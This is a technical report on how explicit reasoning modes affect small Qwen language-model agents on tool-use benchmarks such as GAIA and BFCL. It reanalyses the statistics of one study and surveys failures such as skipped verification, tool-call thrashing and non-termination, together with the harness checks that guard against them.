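# How explicit thinking can disrupt tool use, checking and stopping in small language-model agents

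## Small models, tool loops and thinking modes

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly calls tools, such as web search or a calculator, and reads the results until it has an answer. Many models can also write out their reasoning before they act, which usually helps on exam-style problems. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen3.5-2B scores 66.5% with reasoning and 55.3% without it. But *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (Żywot, Chen and de Rijke, 2026) reports that when small Qwen3 models ran as agents, letting every component reason freely often lowered the score.

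A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It produces tokens one at a time, and each depends on all the text before it. Reasoning text can therefore change what the model does next, including its tool calls, because it becomes part of the input. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. "Small" here means up to about 8 billion parameters (8B), with 14B and 32B models as comparisons.

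### The agent loop

A tool call is text in a fixed format. The model can't search the web itself, so it writes something like `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "population of Luxembourg"}}`. The surrounding program recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If the model gets the tool's name wrong, the program can't run the search.

Take an invented question: "Which country has more people per square kilometre, Germany or Luxembourg? Answer in one word." A successful run might go like this:

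1. The model calls the search tool. The program returns roughly 84 million people on 357,000 square kilometres for Germany, and 670,000 people on 2,586 for Luxembourg.
2. The model calls a code tool to do the two divisions and gets back about 235 and 259.
3. The model writes "Luxembourg" and no tool call. The program takes that as the final answer and stops.

With explicit thinking on, the model starts each of these turns with a block of reasoning. In the first block, it might plan to find both populations and both areas, then divide. In the second, it would pick the four numbers out of the search result, and in the third, it would compare the quotients and note the one-word limit. Any of these blocks can also lead the model away from these steps. If it concludes in the first block that Germany is obviously the more crowded country, it may never run the search.

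*PACT* (2026), a paper on training such agents, breaks a run down in the same way. Each turn $t$ is a triple $(u_t, a_t, o_t)$ of reasoning, tool call and returned result. A run is a sequence of these triples followed by a final answer $y$. The loop also ends when it reaches a preset maximum number of turns, in which case there may be no $y$.

Many agents divide the work further. An orchestrator, or planner, chooses the tools and gives the final answer, while sub-agents each handle one kind of task, such as searching or coding. The roles don't require different models; Żywot and colleagues used a single model for all of them and changed only its instructions. This division lets a developer switch reasoning on in the orchestrator and leave it off in the sub-agents.

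### GAIA and BFCL

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is one of two benchmarks that recur in research on these agents. It has 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. One asks for the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than about five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can require arbitrarily long sequences of actions. People answered 92% correctly, against 15% for GPT-4 with plugins at the time. By October 2025, the best GAIA score in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was about 65%, from a large model.

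Grading on GAIA is close to exact matching. Models are instructed to answer with a number, a comma-separated list or as few words as possible, so a correct fact inside a paragraph can still score zero. Researchers commonly use the public validation set of 165 questions, which has 53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3. The set is small, so one question is worth 0.6 percentage points of the total score, and one lucky answer at Level 3 raises the score for that level by almost four points.

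The second benchmark, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* by Patil, Mao and colleagues, tests the tool call itself. It grades a call largely by its structure, using software that parses the call and checks it against a reference without having to run every tool. It also tests whether a model recognises when no call is appropriate. In multi-turn tasks, where a user makes several requests in a row, the grader compares the state of a simulated system after the calls with the expected state. Version 3 has 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn cases, according to *LoopTool* (2025). Version 4 adds web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* documentation, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

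Even within a version, small score differences can be misleading. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that changing only the random seed shifted multi-turn scores by up to about 3%. Passing the conversation history as separate messages instead of one long block of text raised scores by 6 to 8%. Scores are much safer to compare within a study than across studies.

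### Thinking modes and thinking budgets

Early reasoning models reasoned on every request. Newer ones often let developers switch reasoning on or off without changing the model's parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team trained the largest Qwen3 models. The team first fine-tuned a model on worked examples of long reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Next, they fine-tuned it on a mix of examples, some with a full reasoning block before the response and some with an empty one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including tool use with feedback from real environments.

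The Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B learned to reason and switch modes from larger models, through a method that needed less compute. They first trained on responses that larger models had written in both thinking and non-thinking modes. Each small model then wrote its own responses, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of a 32B or 235B teacher.

Special markers enclose the reasoning block. To turn thinking off, the program places an empty block at the start of the model's turn, and the model, which was trained on many such examples, goes straight to the response. Qwen3 also responds to a flag typed in the user's message. Qwen3.5 officially supports only the software setting. Qwen ships the 9B model with thinking on and the 2B model with thinking off, so a developer who swaps one for the other and keeps the default settings also changes whether the model thinks.

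A thinking budget is a setting between thinking on and thinking off that caps the number of reasoning tokens. When Qwen3 reaches the cap, the program stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence telling the model, in effect, that time is short and it must answer now. The model then answers from the reasoning it has produced so far. The Qwen team did not train the model to do this and describes the ability as a by-product of learning both modes.

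*S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, let a model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, cut the text to various token budgets and appended the marker that closes the thinking block. For the Qwen3.5 models, a budget of zero produces the same prompt as turning thinking off. This is not true of several other models, which have an extra setting for thinking mode. With a budget of zero, they were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate than with thinking off.

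A token budget also stops models that get stuck reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) set a limit of 32,000 tokens in its evaluations because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes never closed the reasoning block. Qwen warns of similar loops in the 2B model.

### What happens to earlier reasoning

Before a model receives a conversation, a script called the chat template joins the messages into one string of tokens. The template also determines whether old reasoning is kept. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that Qwen3's template finds the latest user message that is not a tool result, keeps all reasoning after it and removes all reasoning before it.

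In the Germany and Luxembourg run, the reasoning stays in the model's context until it answers. If the user follows up with "And Belgium?", the context still contains the earlier calls, their results and the word "Luxembourg", but not the plan that connected them. In the model card for Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen recommends this deletion, advising developers to keep only the final output of each past turn. It saves tokens and keeps old reasoning from affecting a new task. But an agent program that returns tool results as ordinary user messages would trigger the deletion at every step, which a developer may not expect.

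Some developers think agents lose too much when earlier thinking is discarded. MiniMax (2025) argues that without its earlier plans and intermediate conclusions, a model drifts and corrects itself less well. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains from keeping them, and *DeepTool* (2026) found a gain on all seven benchmarks. But both teams built their systems around reasoning that carries over, so we should expect removing it to do some damage. Alibaba has since added an option to preserve all earlier thinking, in the April 2026 release described in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*. The option is recommended for agents but off by default.

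Measurements conflict on whether keeping the reasoning history helps small models. Liu and colleagues found that it added about 3 to 5% for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multi-turn BFCL. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, saw no such benefit for Qwen3-8B, which succeeded in 34.4% of sessions with the history and 34.9% without it. They ran about 2,380 sessions per condition, and the upper end of their 95% interval was a benefit of 2.2 points. Their test program always kept the reasoning from the current turn, and differences like this between the two test programs may explain the disagreement.

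The same deletion cut the success rate of GLM-Z1-9B, another model of similar size, from 19.2% to 2.7%. Deletion can also do harm without changing the success rate. On one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 tool calls with its history and 410 without it, because it kept repeating reasoning it had already done.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, measured the benefit of reasoning at each step separately from the benefit of keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt. Their agent had to archive unlocked files while background events toggled the locks, and each event named the file but not its new state. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With fresh reasoning at each step, the figure was between 1.4% and 2.3%, whether or not the earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. In episodes twice as long, however, keeping the earlier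 reasoning cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old notes could also mislead the agent, at least when it did not think again before acting. In 75 test cases, an event locked a file after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 cases when the note was kept and in 10 when it was removed. The small agent also did far better in this experiment with reasoning than without, and any general account of how reasoning causes harm has to fit that result.

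### Why use small models as agents

The argument for small agents is mostly about cost. Much of an agent's work is narrow and repetitive, and a large model is an expensive way to do it. Small models can also run on laptops and phones that people already own. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), when compressed, the 9B model needs roughly 6 gigabytes of memory, the 4B about 3, and the 2B less than 2.

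In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on a working home-automation agent. Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.7% at sorting requests by type, close to the 94.4% of Claude Sonnet 5, a large hosted model. At planning, it scored 52% to Claude's 84%. It was also poor at operating devices, and worse than the 2B model. The 4B model took no action on 72.7% of the requests that called for one, while the 2B model switched something on or off for 66.7% of the impossible requests. When the researchers used hosted models only for planning and code-writing, and local models (of up to 26B) for the rest, the system completed 39 of 43 live tasks. Using hosted models for everything gave the same result but cost more than three times as much.

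The better small models now outscore much larger ones from the previous generation on tool-calling benchmarks. On BFCL version 4, Qwen reports 66.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and 50.3 for the 4B model, compared with 49.7 for an 80B model from the Qwen3 generation. Scores drop quickly below 4B, to 43.6 for the 2B model and 25.3 for the 0.8B. Even the 9B model answered only 14.7% of questions correctly on an Artificial Analysis test of factual recall, so a search tool is nearly essential.

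These models use many tokens to reach their scores. With reasoning on, the 2B model produced about 390 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's set of benchmarks, the 9B 260 million, the 4B 240 million and the 0.8B 230 million. Qwen3.5-27B used 98 million on the same questions, and the 397B flagship 86 million. In an agent, this extra token use can recur at every turn, since the model may reason before each tool call as well as before the answer.

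## The GAIA comparison of no thinking, planner-only thinking and full thinking

In a study first released on 16 January 2026, Żywot and colleagues tested whether small models working as agents could match a single large model on GAIA. They varied model size, tool access and which components of the agent could think. Their accuracy table only weakly supports their conclusion that full thinking "often degrades performance". With tools, full thinking lowered the scores of three models and raised the scores of two, and nearly all of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

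### How the agents worked

The team adapted the Agentic-Reasoning framework, in which an orchestrator passes tasks to three sub-agents. The search agent splits a question into smaller queries, then retrieves and filters web pages. The coding agent writes and runs programs for calculations and structured data. The mind-map agent builds a graph of intermediate findings, meant to keep earlier results available during long runs.

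To save GPU memory, the researchers ran all the components on one shared copy of the model. A weak planner therefore always came with equally weak helpers, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them limited the score.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters, as well as 4B-Instruct, a variant tuned to follow instructions. Each model answered the 165 GAIA validation questions in five configurations. Two had no tools, one with thinking off and one with thinking on. The other three had the same set of tools and differed in whether they used no thinking, planner-only thinking or full thinking. An agent could make at most 15 tool calls per question, and a run that hit this limit without an answer counted as wrong.

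The January version had no configuration in which only the sub-agents used thinking, so its only evidence about thinking in the sub-agents is the difference between planner-only and full thinking. The revised experiment added a configuration with thinking only in the sub-agents.

It is also unclear what thinking meant for 4B-Instruct. In one example, Żywot and colleagues identify this model as 4B-Instruct-2507. According to Qwen's *Quickstart*, the Instruct-2507 models support only non-thinking mode and never produce a thinking block, although they may reason step by step in their ordinary output on complex tasks. Any extra reasoning in the 4B-Instruct runs must have come from something other than the usual thinking switch, such as a prompt. The other four models have a real thinking mode, so they are a cleaner test.

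### Accuracy with tools

The table gives the accuracy of each agent, with the number of correct answers out of 165 in brackets.

| Model | No thinking | Planner-only thinking | Full thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B-Instruct | 16.36% (27) | 18.18% (30) | 15.76% (26) |
| 4B | 13.33% (22) | 10.91% (18) | 9.09% (15) |
| 8B | 10.30% (17) | 12.73% (21) | 16.36% (27) |
| 14B | 17.58% (29) | 19.39% (32) | 20.61% (34) |
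| 32B | 25.45% (42) | 20.61% (34) | 23.03% (38) |

The 4B model fits the study's conclusion best. Its overall accuracy fell with planner-only thinking and again with full thinking. The whole loss was on Level 2 questions, which take several steps and more than one tool. Level 2 accuracy dropped from 16.28% without thinking to 6.98% with planner-only thinking and 3.49% with full thinking. Level 1 accuracy rose from 15.09% to 20.75% in both thinking settings.

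By contrast, full thinking raised the 8B model's accuracy from 10.30% to 16.36%, with gains at Level 1 (18.87% to 30.19%) and Level 2 (6.98% to 11.63%). Żywot and colleagues note that its planner also failed more often with full thinking, even though the agent answered more questions correctly.

For the 32B model, accuracy fell from 25.45% without thinking to 23.03% with full thinking and 20.61% with planner-only thinking. The researchers single out the drop at Level 3 from 11.54% to 3.85%, but this is a difference of only two correct answers, from three to one out of 26.

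Planner-only thinking beat no thinking for 4B-Instruct, 8B and 14B, but did worse for 4B and 32B. The 8B, 14B and 32B models scored higher when every component could think than when only the planner could. Based on these scores, a developer would have little reason to limit thinking to the planner.

All of these scores are low for GAIA. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists agents with accuracies from 12.9% to 79.2%, and most of the agents here would be near the bottom. When an agent gets only 15 to 40 questions right, a few answers can change whether thinking seems to help or hurt.

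Tools had a much clearer effect. Without thinking, they raised every model's score and increased the total number of correct answers across the five models from 64 to 137. 4B-Instruct answered 30 questions correctly with tools and planner-only thinking, while the 32B model answered 21 correctly with thinking but no tools. Without tools, thinking raised the total from 64 to 79. The 8B model scored 6.06% with and without thinking, although Żywot and colleagues describe the gain as consistent at all sizes.

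### Tool calls rose with thinking

Both thinking settings increased total tool calls at every model size. Search made up roughly 70 to 90% of calls. Without thinking, the agents mostly searched and used code only when a question explicitly needed a calculation. Planner-only thinking produced the most varied use of tools, especially in the 8B agent, where the mind map accounted for up to 29.4% of calls. With full thinking, the 14B and 32B agents kept a fairly stable mix of tools, while the smaller agents' mix was more erratic.

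Calls rose for all five models, while accuracy with full thinking rose for two and fell for three, so the extra calls alone can't explain the drops in accuracy. They do make runs more likely to hit the 15-call limit, so some of the failures may depend on where the researchers set that limit.

Żywot and colleagues also found that total calls peaked at Level 2 and fell at Level 3, even though Level 3 is harder. They suggest that on the hardest questions, the agent's plan may fail so early that it never calls the right tools. A simpler possible explanation is that Level 3 has far fewer questions. If the totals are plain sums, as their name suggests, an agent would have to make more than three times as many calls per question at Level 3 to match the Level 2 total.

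### The proposed explanation

Żywot and colleagues attribute the harm in the 4B models to "reasoning-action misalignment". In their account, a small model writes long or poor reasoning that wanders from the task. Because the next tool call depends on that reasoning, the model may choose the wrong tool, send it a vague request or treat an invented intermediate result as fact. The failures they describe are skipped verification, tool-call thrashing, failure to stop and drift from the required output format.

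This mechanism is plausible, and the researchers support it with individual questions whose outcome changed when they switched thinking on. Such cases can show that a failure happens, but not how often, or whether thinking prevents as many errors as it causes.

They suggest that the 32B model, by contrast, may coordinate its tools well enough without written reasoning, so the reasoning adds only redundant steps and more chances to go wrong. On this account, thinking helps the 8B and 14B models but hurts the 4B model, which is too weak to reason well, and the 32B model, which doesn't need to. This could be true, but the same pattern could also appear if thinking had little effect at any size and the scores varied by chance.

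### How much of this could be chance

Żywot and colleagues give no error bars or significance tests, so the calculations from here on are this report's own. They start from the published percentages, converted to numbers of questions.

The 4B model's score fell from 13.33% to 9.09%, or from 22 correct answers to 15. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the two scores are treated as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is about 3.5 points, for a difference of 4.2 points. If thinking had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 22% of the time.

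| Model | Change with full thinking | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | −4.2 points | −11.0 to +2.6 |
| 8B | +6.1 points | −1.2 to +13.4 |
| 32B | −2.4 points | −11.7 to +6.8 |

All three intervals include zero. With scores around 15%, the true difference would have to be about 11 points for a comparison of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The largest difference between thinking settings in the accuracy table is 6.1 points.

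These intervals are probably wider than they need to be, because both settings faced the same questions. Some GAIA questions are easy for nearly any agent, and others are out of reach for all of them. Comparing the settings question by question removes much of this shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons because they give more statistical power at no extra cost. In Miller's formula, the standard error of the difference between settings A and B becomes

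$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores on each question. The more the two settings succeed on the same questions, the smaller the error. But the correlation can't be calculated from totals. It requires a list of which questions each agent got right, and the published table has only percentages.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend McNemar's test for paired results like these. The test counts only the questions on which the two settings had different outcomes. If thinking makes no difference, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either setting.

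The 4B totals of 22 and 15 could reflect very different numbers of questions on which only one setting succeeded. Thinking might have lost seven questions and gained none, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Or the two settings might have succeeded on entirely different questions, so that thinking lost 22 and gained 15, a split that could easily happen by chance.

At Level 1, the 4B model went from 8 correct answers to 11, so it gained at least three questions. It gained at least one more at Level 3, where it went from none to one, and lost at least 11 at Level 2, where it went from 14 to 3. The most lopsided result consistent with the table is therefore 11 questions lost and four gained. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the overall fall could not be significant at the usual 5% level, even with the full list of answers.

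### The Level 2 fall

The drop from 14 to 3 correct answers at Level 2 is the strongest evidence of harm in the table. If the two results are treated as coming from separate groups of 86 questions, a gap at least this large would occur by chance slightly less than 1% of the time. McNemar's test would give a figure between about 0.1% and 1.3%, depending on how many of the three questions the agent got right with thinking it also got right without thinking.

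This comparison stands out partly because there are 30 to choose from. Two thinking settings are each compared with no thinking, for five models at three levels. Mandujano Reyes (2026) argues in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that claims ranking several models need both question-level pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 30, which gives about 0.17%. The 4B result would meet that threshold only if the agent without thinking had also answered those three questions correctly.

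The starting score also looks suspiciously high. Without thinking, the 4B agent did better at Level 2 (16.28%, or 14 correct answers) than at Level 1 (15.09%), although Level 2 is harder. None of the other 24 rows in the full results table shows this pattern. The agent also answered more Level 2 questions correctly than either 4B-Instruct or the 8B model did without thinking. If 14 was a lucky score, part of the fall is a return to normal. The fall to six correct answers with planner-only thinking isn't independent confirmation, because it is measured against the same 14.

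Żywot and colleagues conclude that, for small models, thinking is most fragile at Level 2, where an agent has to retrieve facts, compute with them and format the answer. But among the small models, only the 4B model shows this. With full thinking, 4B-Instruct went from 11 correct answers to 12 at Level 2, and the 8B model went from 6 to 10.

### The average across models

Adding up the five models gives the following numbers of correct answers.

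| GAIA level | Answers graded per setting | No thinking | Planner-only thinking | Full thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 265 | 66 | 76 | 79 |
| Level 2 | 430 | 67 | 52 | 58 |
| Level 3 | 130 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 825 | 137 | 135 | 140 |

The totals correspond to accuracies of 16.6%, 16.4% and 17.0%, so the average effect of thinking is close to zero. It is also close to zero for the models up to 8B, which got 66 answers right without thinking, 69 with planner-only thinking and 68 with full thinking.

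The near-zero average could hide opposite effects at different levels. Thinking seems to help at Level 1 and hurt at Level 2, though chance could easily produce either difference when the results are treated as separate samples. If the pattern is real, it may be because longer tasks give reasoning more opportunities to disrupt the agent.

Thinking might also help some models and harm others, as Żywot and colleagues propose. With full thinking, the five models' scores changed by −1, −7, +10, +5 and −4 questions. Cochran's Q, a standard test of whether such changes vary more than chance would explain, compares their spread with their standard errors. Q would average 4 if thinking had the same underlying effect on all five models, and here it is about 4.9. A paired analysis would be more sensitive and might find real differences between the models, but the published scores don't establish any.

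The results also don't prove that thinking has no effect. If all 825 answers in each setting were independent, the interval around the average difference would be about 3.6 points either way. But five models answered the same 165 questions, so the answers aren't independent. Miller found that accounting for related questions can make standard errors more than three times as large, while comparing the settings question by question would make them smaller. An average benefit or harm of a few points is still possible.

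### One run per setting

Żywot and colleagues report one score for each configuration and mention no repeated runs, random seeds or sampling temperature. This matters because a language model normally chooses each token partly at random, and temperature controls how random the choice is. For thinking mode, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and warns against always taking the most probable token because doing so can cause endless repetition. If the researchers always took the most probable token, that could have caused some of the runs that never finished.

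Mustahsan and colleagues measured how much GAIA results vary by running agents 64 times on each question of the same validation set. They separated variation due to differences in question difficulty from variation due to an agent's inconsistency on the same question. For GPT-4o with search, which averaged 6.6% at Level 3, inconsistency accounted for about 70% of the variation at that level, and they called single-run results there essentially unreliable. On these figures, that agent's Level 3 score would typically shift by about one question from run to run. No agent in the January study got more than three Level 3 questions right, so the differences between its agents at that level are weak evidence.

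The best comparison for the 32B model comes from coding. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Qwen3-32B ten times on 500 software tasks at Qwen's recommended temperature. In one of their two agent programs, it averaged 23.9%, with runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. Across all their agents, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in how the hardware processes a request can still change a token.

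In one of their cases, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. They made different first tool calls, and only one solved the task. Żywot and colleagues blame the harm from thinking on this same dependence on earlier text, but here both runs had thinking on, and chance determined which one succeeded.

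GAIA's validation set is about a third the size of that coding benchmark, so its scores should be noisier. If the underlying randomness were similar, a single GAIA score would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, the same size as the 32B model's fall with full thinking. By the method Bjarnason and colleagues use to plan experiments, reliably detecting a fall of that size would take about 16 runs per setting, and detecting the 4B model's fall of 4.2 points would take about six.

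## What goes wrong in the recorded runs

Accuracy scores don't show what an agent did on a question, so Żywot and colleagues also published pairs of runs in which the same agent was given the same question with thinking off and with thinking on. In the first version of their paper, the pairs illustrate four failures: skipped verification, tool-call thrashing, non-termination and output-format drift. The revised version, which has a rebuilt agent and new examples, adds two more: thinking biases a search query towards the model's prior assumptions, and the agent gives up on a source without trying it. All four original failures also occur in agents with thinking off.

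### What a pair of runs can show

The researchers chose pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. A developer can use the log of tool calls to see how each failure unfolded and to help decide where the surrounding program should step in. But these pairs can't be used to estimate how common a failure is, because they leave out every question on which thinking made no difference.

The recorded runs can't show that thinking caused a failure. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 30% of the time, whether or not it thinks. If it runs once in each setting, exactly one of the two answers will be correct 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and in half of those cases the run with thinking will be the wrong one. A set of 165 such questions will therefore contain apparent examples of thinking doing harm, and of it helping, even if it does neither. To establish the cause, researchers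 would have to run each question many times in both settings. They could also replay a run up to the step where it went wrong and repeat only that step, with thinking on and off.

In the revised pairs, every component is Qwen3-8B, and thinking is either off everywhere or on only in the orchestrator. The failures in these pairs therefore happened under orchestrator-only thinking, so turning thinking off in the sub-agents is not enough to prevent them.

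### Skipped verification

Skipped verification means answering without the search or computation that would have checked the answer. In one GAIA question, the agent gets a file showing a road and the houses along it, and has to find the smallest number of cell towers needed to cover every house. With thinking off, the agent made one code call and correctly answered 3. With thinking on, it made no calls and answered 0, which even a crude check would have shown to be wrong, since zero towers can't cover any houses.

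Żywot and colleagues put in the same category a question that asks which two capitals of ASEAN countries are furthest apart. ASEAN had ten members when GAIA came out, so answering it means comparing 45 distances, which is best done with code. The revised paper describes a similar case. The orchestrator worked through a computation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, although without explicit thinking it had used the code tool and answered correctly.

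Agents also skip checks when thinking is off. In the revised paper, the orchestrator with thinking off often stopped at the first plausible guess from memory, and switching thinking on led it to plan a search. A missing tool call is not always a failure, however. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, orchestrator thinking cut the number of tool calls from 72 to 5 while accuracy rose by 16 points. Requiring the agent to use a tool on every GPQA question would mostly waste calls.

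A better guard would require particular checks for particular kinds of task. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on agents that use large models. Before each tool call, a second model checked whether the agent had skipped a required tool, sent bad arguments or made a redundant call. If it found a problem, the agent got feedback and up to two chances to revise its plan. With a Claude Opus 4.5 agent, the guard turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 runs that had passed. Missing calls were that agent's most common failure, at 46%, but the three checks ran together, so we can't tell how much the check for skipped tools contributed.

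This guard would have missed the cell-tower failure because it acts when an agent proposes a tool call, and that agent proposed none. To catch the error, the program would have to check the run when the model offers its final answer.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested four models from 0.75B to 4.7B, all with thinking off. Their agent program, Mingbird, runs six checks when a model reports that it has finished. One rejects runs in which the agent did no work, and another looks for the files it was supposed to write. Turning off all six checks lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.080 for the smallest model and 0.117 for the 1.9B model. The scores of the two larger models barely changed, and all four differences were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest effect was on the 1.9B model, which left 3 of 18 tasks with no output when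 the checks were off and none when they were on.

It also matters whether the program enforces a check or only tells the model about it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested seven models on faults that made a tool return a wrong count without raising an error. With no guard, agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. A warning reduced this only to 70.1%, but a warning plus a short prompt allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced it to 18.2%. When the program acted on the evidence of a fault, only 1.7% were wrong, and accuracy on runs without faults stayed the same. The guard did much worse on six other types of fault, which the researchers wrote after finalizing its design. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5% on these faults, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%.

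Small models can also pass a check without getting the right answer. In *Show Your Work* (2026), ten open models read company filings and had to give evidence that a program could check. If the check failed, the model got another attempt. These retries raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 points. For four of the models, they also significantly increased the number of confident wrong answers, because a model could keep a wrong value and find a line in the filing that happened to contain it.

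### Bent queries and untried sources

The revised paper adds two failures closely related to skipped verification. In the first, thinking brought up a strong belief about part of the question, and the orchestrator wrote a search query to confirm it. The run without thinking used a direct, neutral query and found the answer in one search.

In the second run, the orchestrator reasoned about whether it could reach a particular version of an online document before trying to retrieve it. It wrongly concluded that it couldn't and, without running a search, returned a disclaimer instead of the one-word answer the question required.

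Prior knowledge can also improve a query. For another question, the agent had to name the two-word type of model that appears in studies of customer retention by Manash Pratim Kashyap and P. S. Fader. Without thinking, it sent a generic query and answered "discrete time". With thinking, it recalled Fader's work on probabilistic models of customer behaviour, searched for "Kashyap Fader customer retention common model type 2018 2019" and found the right answer, "beta geometric". The recalled knowledge helped focus the search without adding a guess at the answer to the query.

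A program could flag queries that contain names or terms found neither in the question nor in earlier results. Adding a remembered term is often good searching, so this check would raise many false alarms. It would be safer to run a neutral query as well than to block the original. It is easier to catch a model that calls a source unavailable without trying to retrieve it, because the program can reject the answer unless the log contains a failed attempt.

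### Tool-call thrashing

Thrashing means repeated or drifting tool calls that bring the agent no closer to an answer. In one GAIA question, the agent must find whom an actor played in the Polish series *Magda M.*, given only that he played Ray in the Polish version of *Everybody Loves Raymond*. The agent needed two searches with thinking off, but with thinking on it made seven and got the answer wrong.

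Seven searches don't necessarily mean an agent is thrashing, since a hard question may need that many. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that agents that searched more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.77. But agents that often jumped to a new angle did no worse, so a change of direction is a poor sign of trouble. Repetition can also be ambiguous. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million real search requests, found that repetition reached about 43% by the ninth step in one type of session, but the logs couldn't show whether those agents were stuck or double-checking.

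*DeLoop* (2026) has a stricter definition that a program can apply. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$, $o_t$ the result, and $\kappa$ a function that removes differences in formatting from the call. Step $t$ is a repeat if

$$(\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_i), o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t.$$

A call counts as a repeat only if both the call and its result match an earlier one, because the same call can return something new if the environment has changed. In one run, a Qwen3-8B agent counting clusters of servers on a grid was supposed to find an unvisited server and then mark it as visited. It searched three times without marking anything, so it got the same coordinates each time, and the second and third searches were repeats. This definition doesn't cover drift, where every query is different and none of them helps.

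The usual guard against repeated calls is a duplicate-call detector. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that turns each tool name and its arguments into a short fingerprint and looks for matches among the 20 most recent calls. It catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added it after finding that step limits were too coarse to catch them.

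A reworded query gets a different fingerprint, so this detector would miss it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a second model to catch rewording in submitted answers. If an agent submits three or more answers in a row without running code in between, GPT-4o-mini checks whether they all mean the same thing, and the program ends the run if they do. A developer could apply the same test to search queries.

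Wang and Huang tested such a guard on a 0.75B-parameter model. Their rule blocks a tool after eight calls in a row, or after four identical calls. Across 18 tasks, the average score was 0.411 higher with the rule on than with it off. The size of the gain is uncertain, because they ran each task only once per setting, and rerunning an unchanged setup moved a task's score by 0.37 on average. But on eight tasks, the agent produced a required file only when the rule was on, and the reverse never happened. If the rule made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

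The same study shows that an agent can get stuck repeating a failed call with thinking off. In a rival program without this guard, the 0.75B model tried to list a directory 274 times, and 273 of the calls were identical. Each call failed and added an error message to the model's context, until the context window was full. In Mingbird, which blocked the repeated call and cleared part of the context, the same model finished the task with a score of 0.786.

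Wang and Huang's rule might not have stopped the *Magda M.* run. The run made seven searches, one short of the rule's limit on consecutive calls, and the other limit applies only if four of the queries were identical. A lower limit would stop more runs like this but would also interrupt legitimate long searches.

Stopping a loop doesn't guarantee success either. In *RADAgent*, Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran a 30B model on a genetics workflow. When their program detected repeated identical calls, it prompted the model to stop using tools and write a summary. This ended 12 of 14 loops, but the step still failed in 4 of those 12 cases. In *DeLoop*, a guard that blocked exact duplicates cut the rate of executed repeat calls to 5.7%, but the agent kept proposing them, so the guard saved no tokens.

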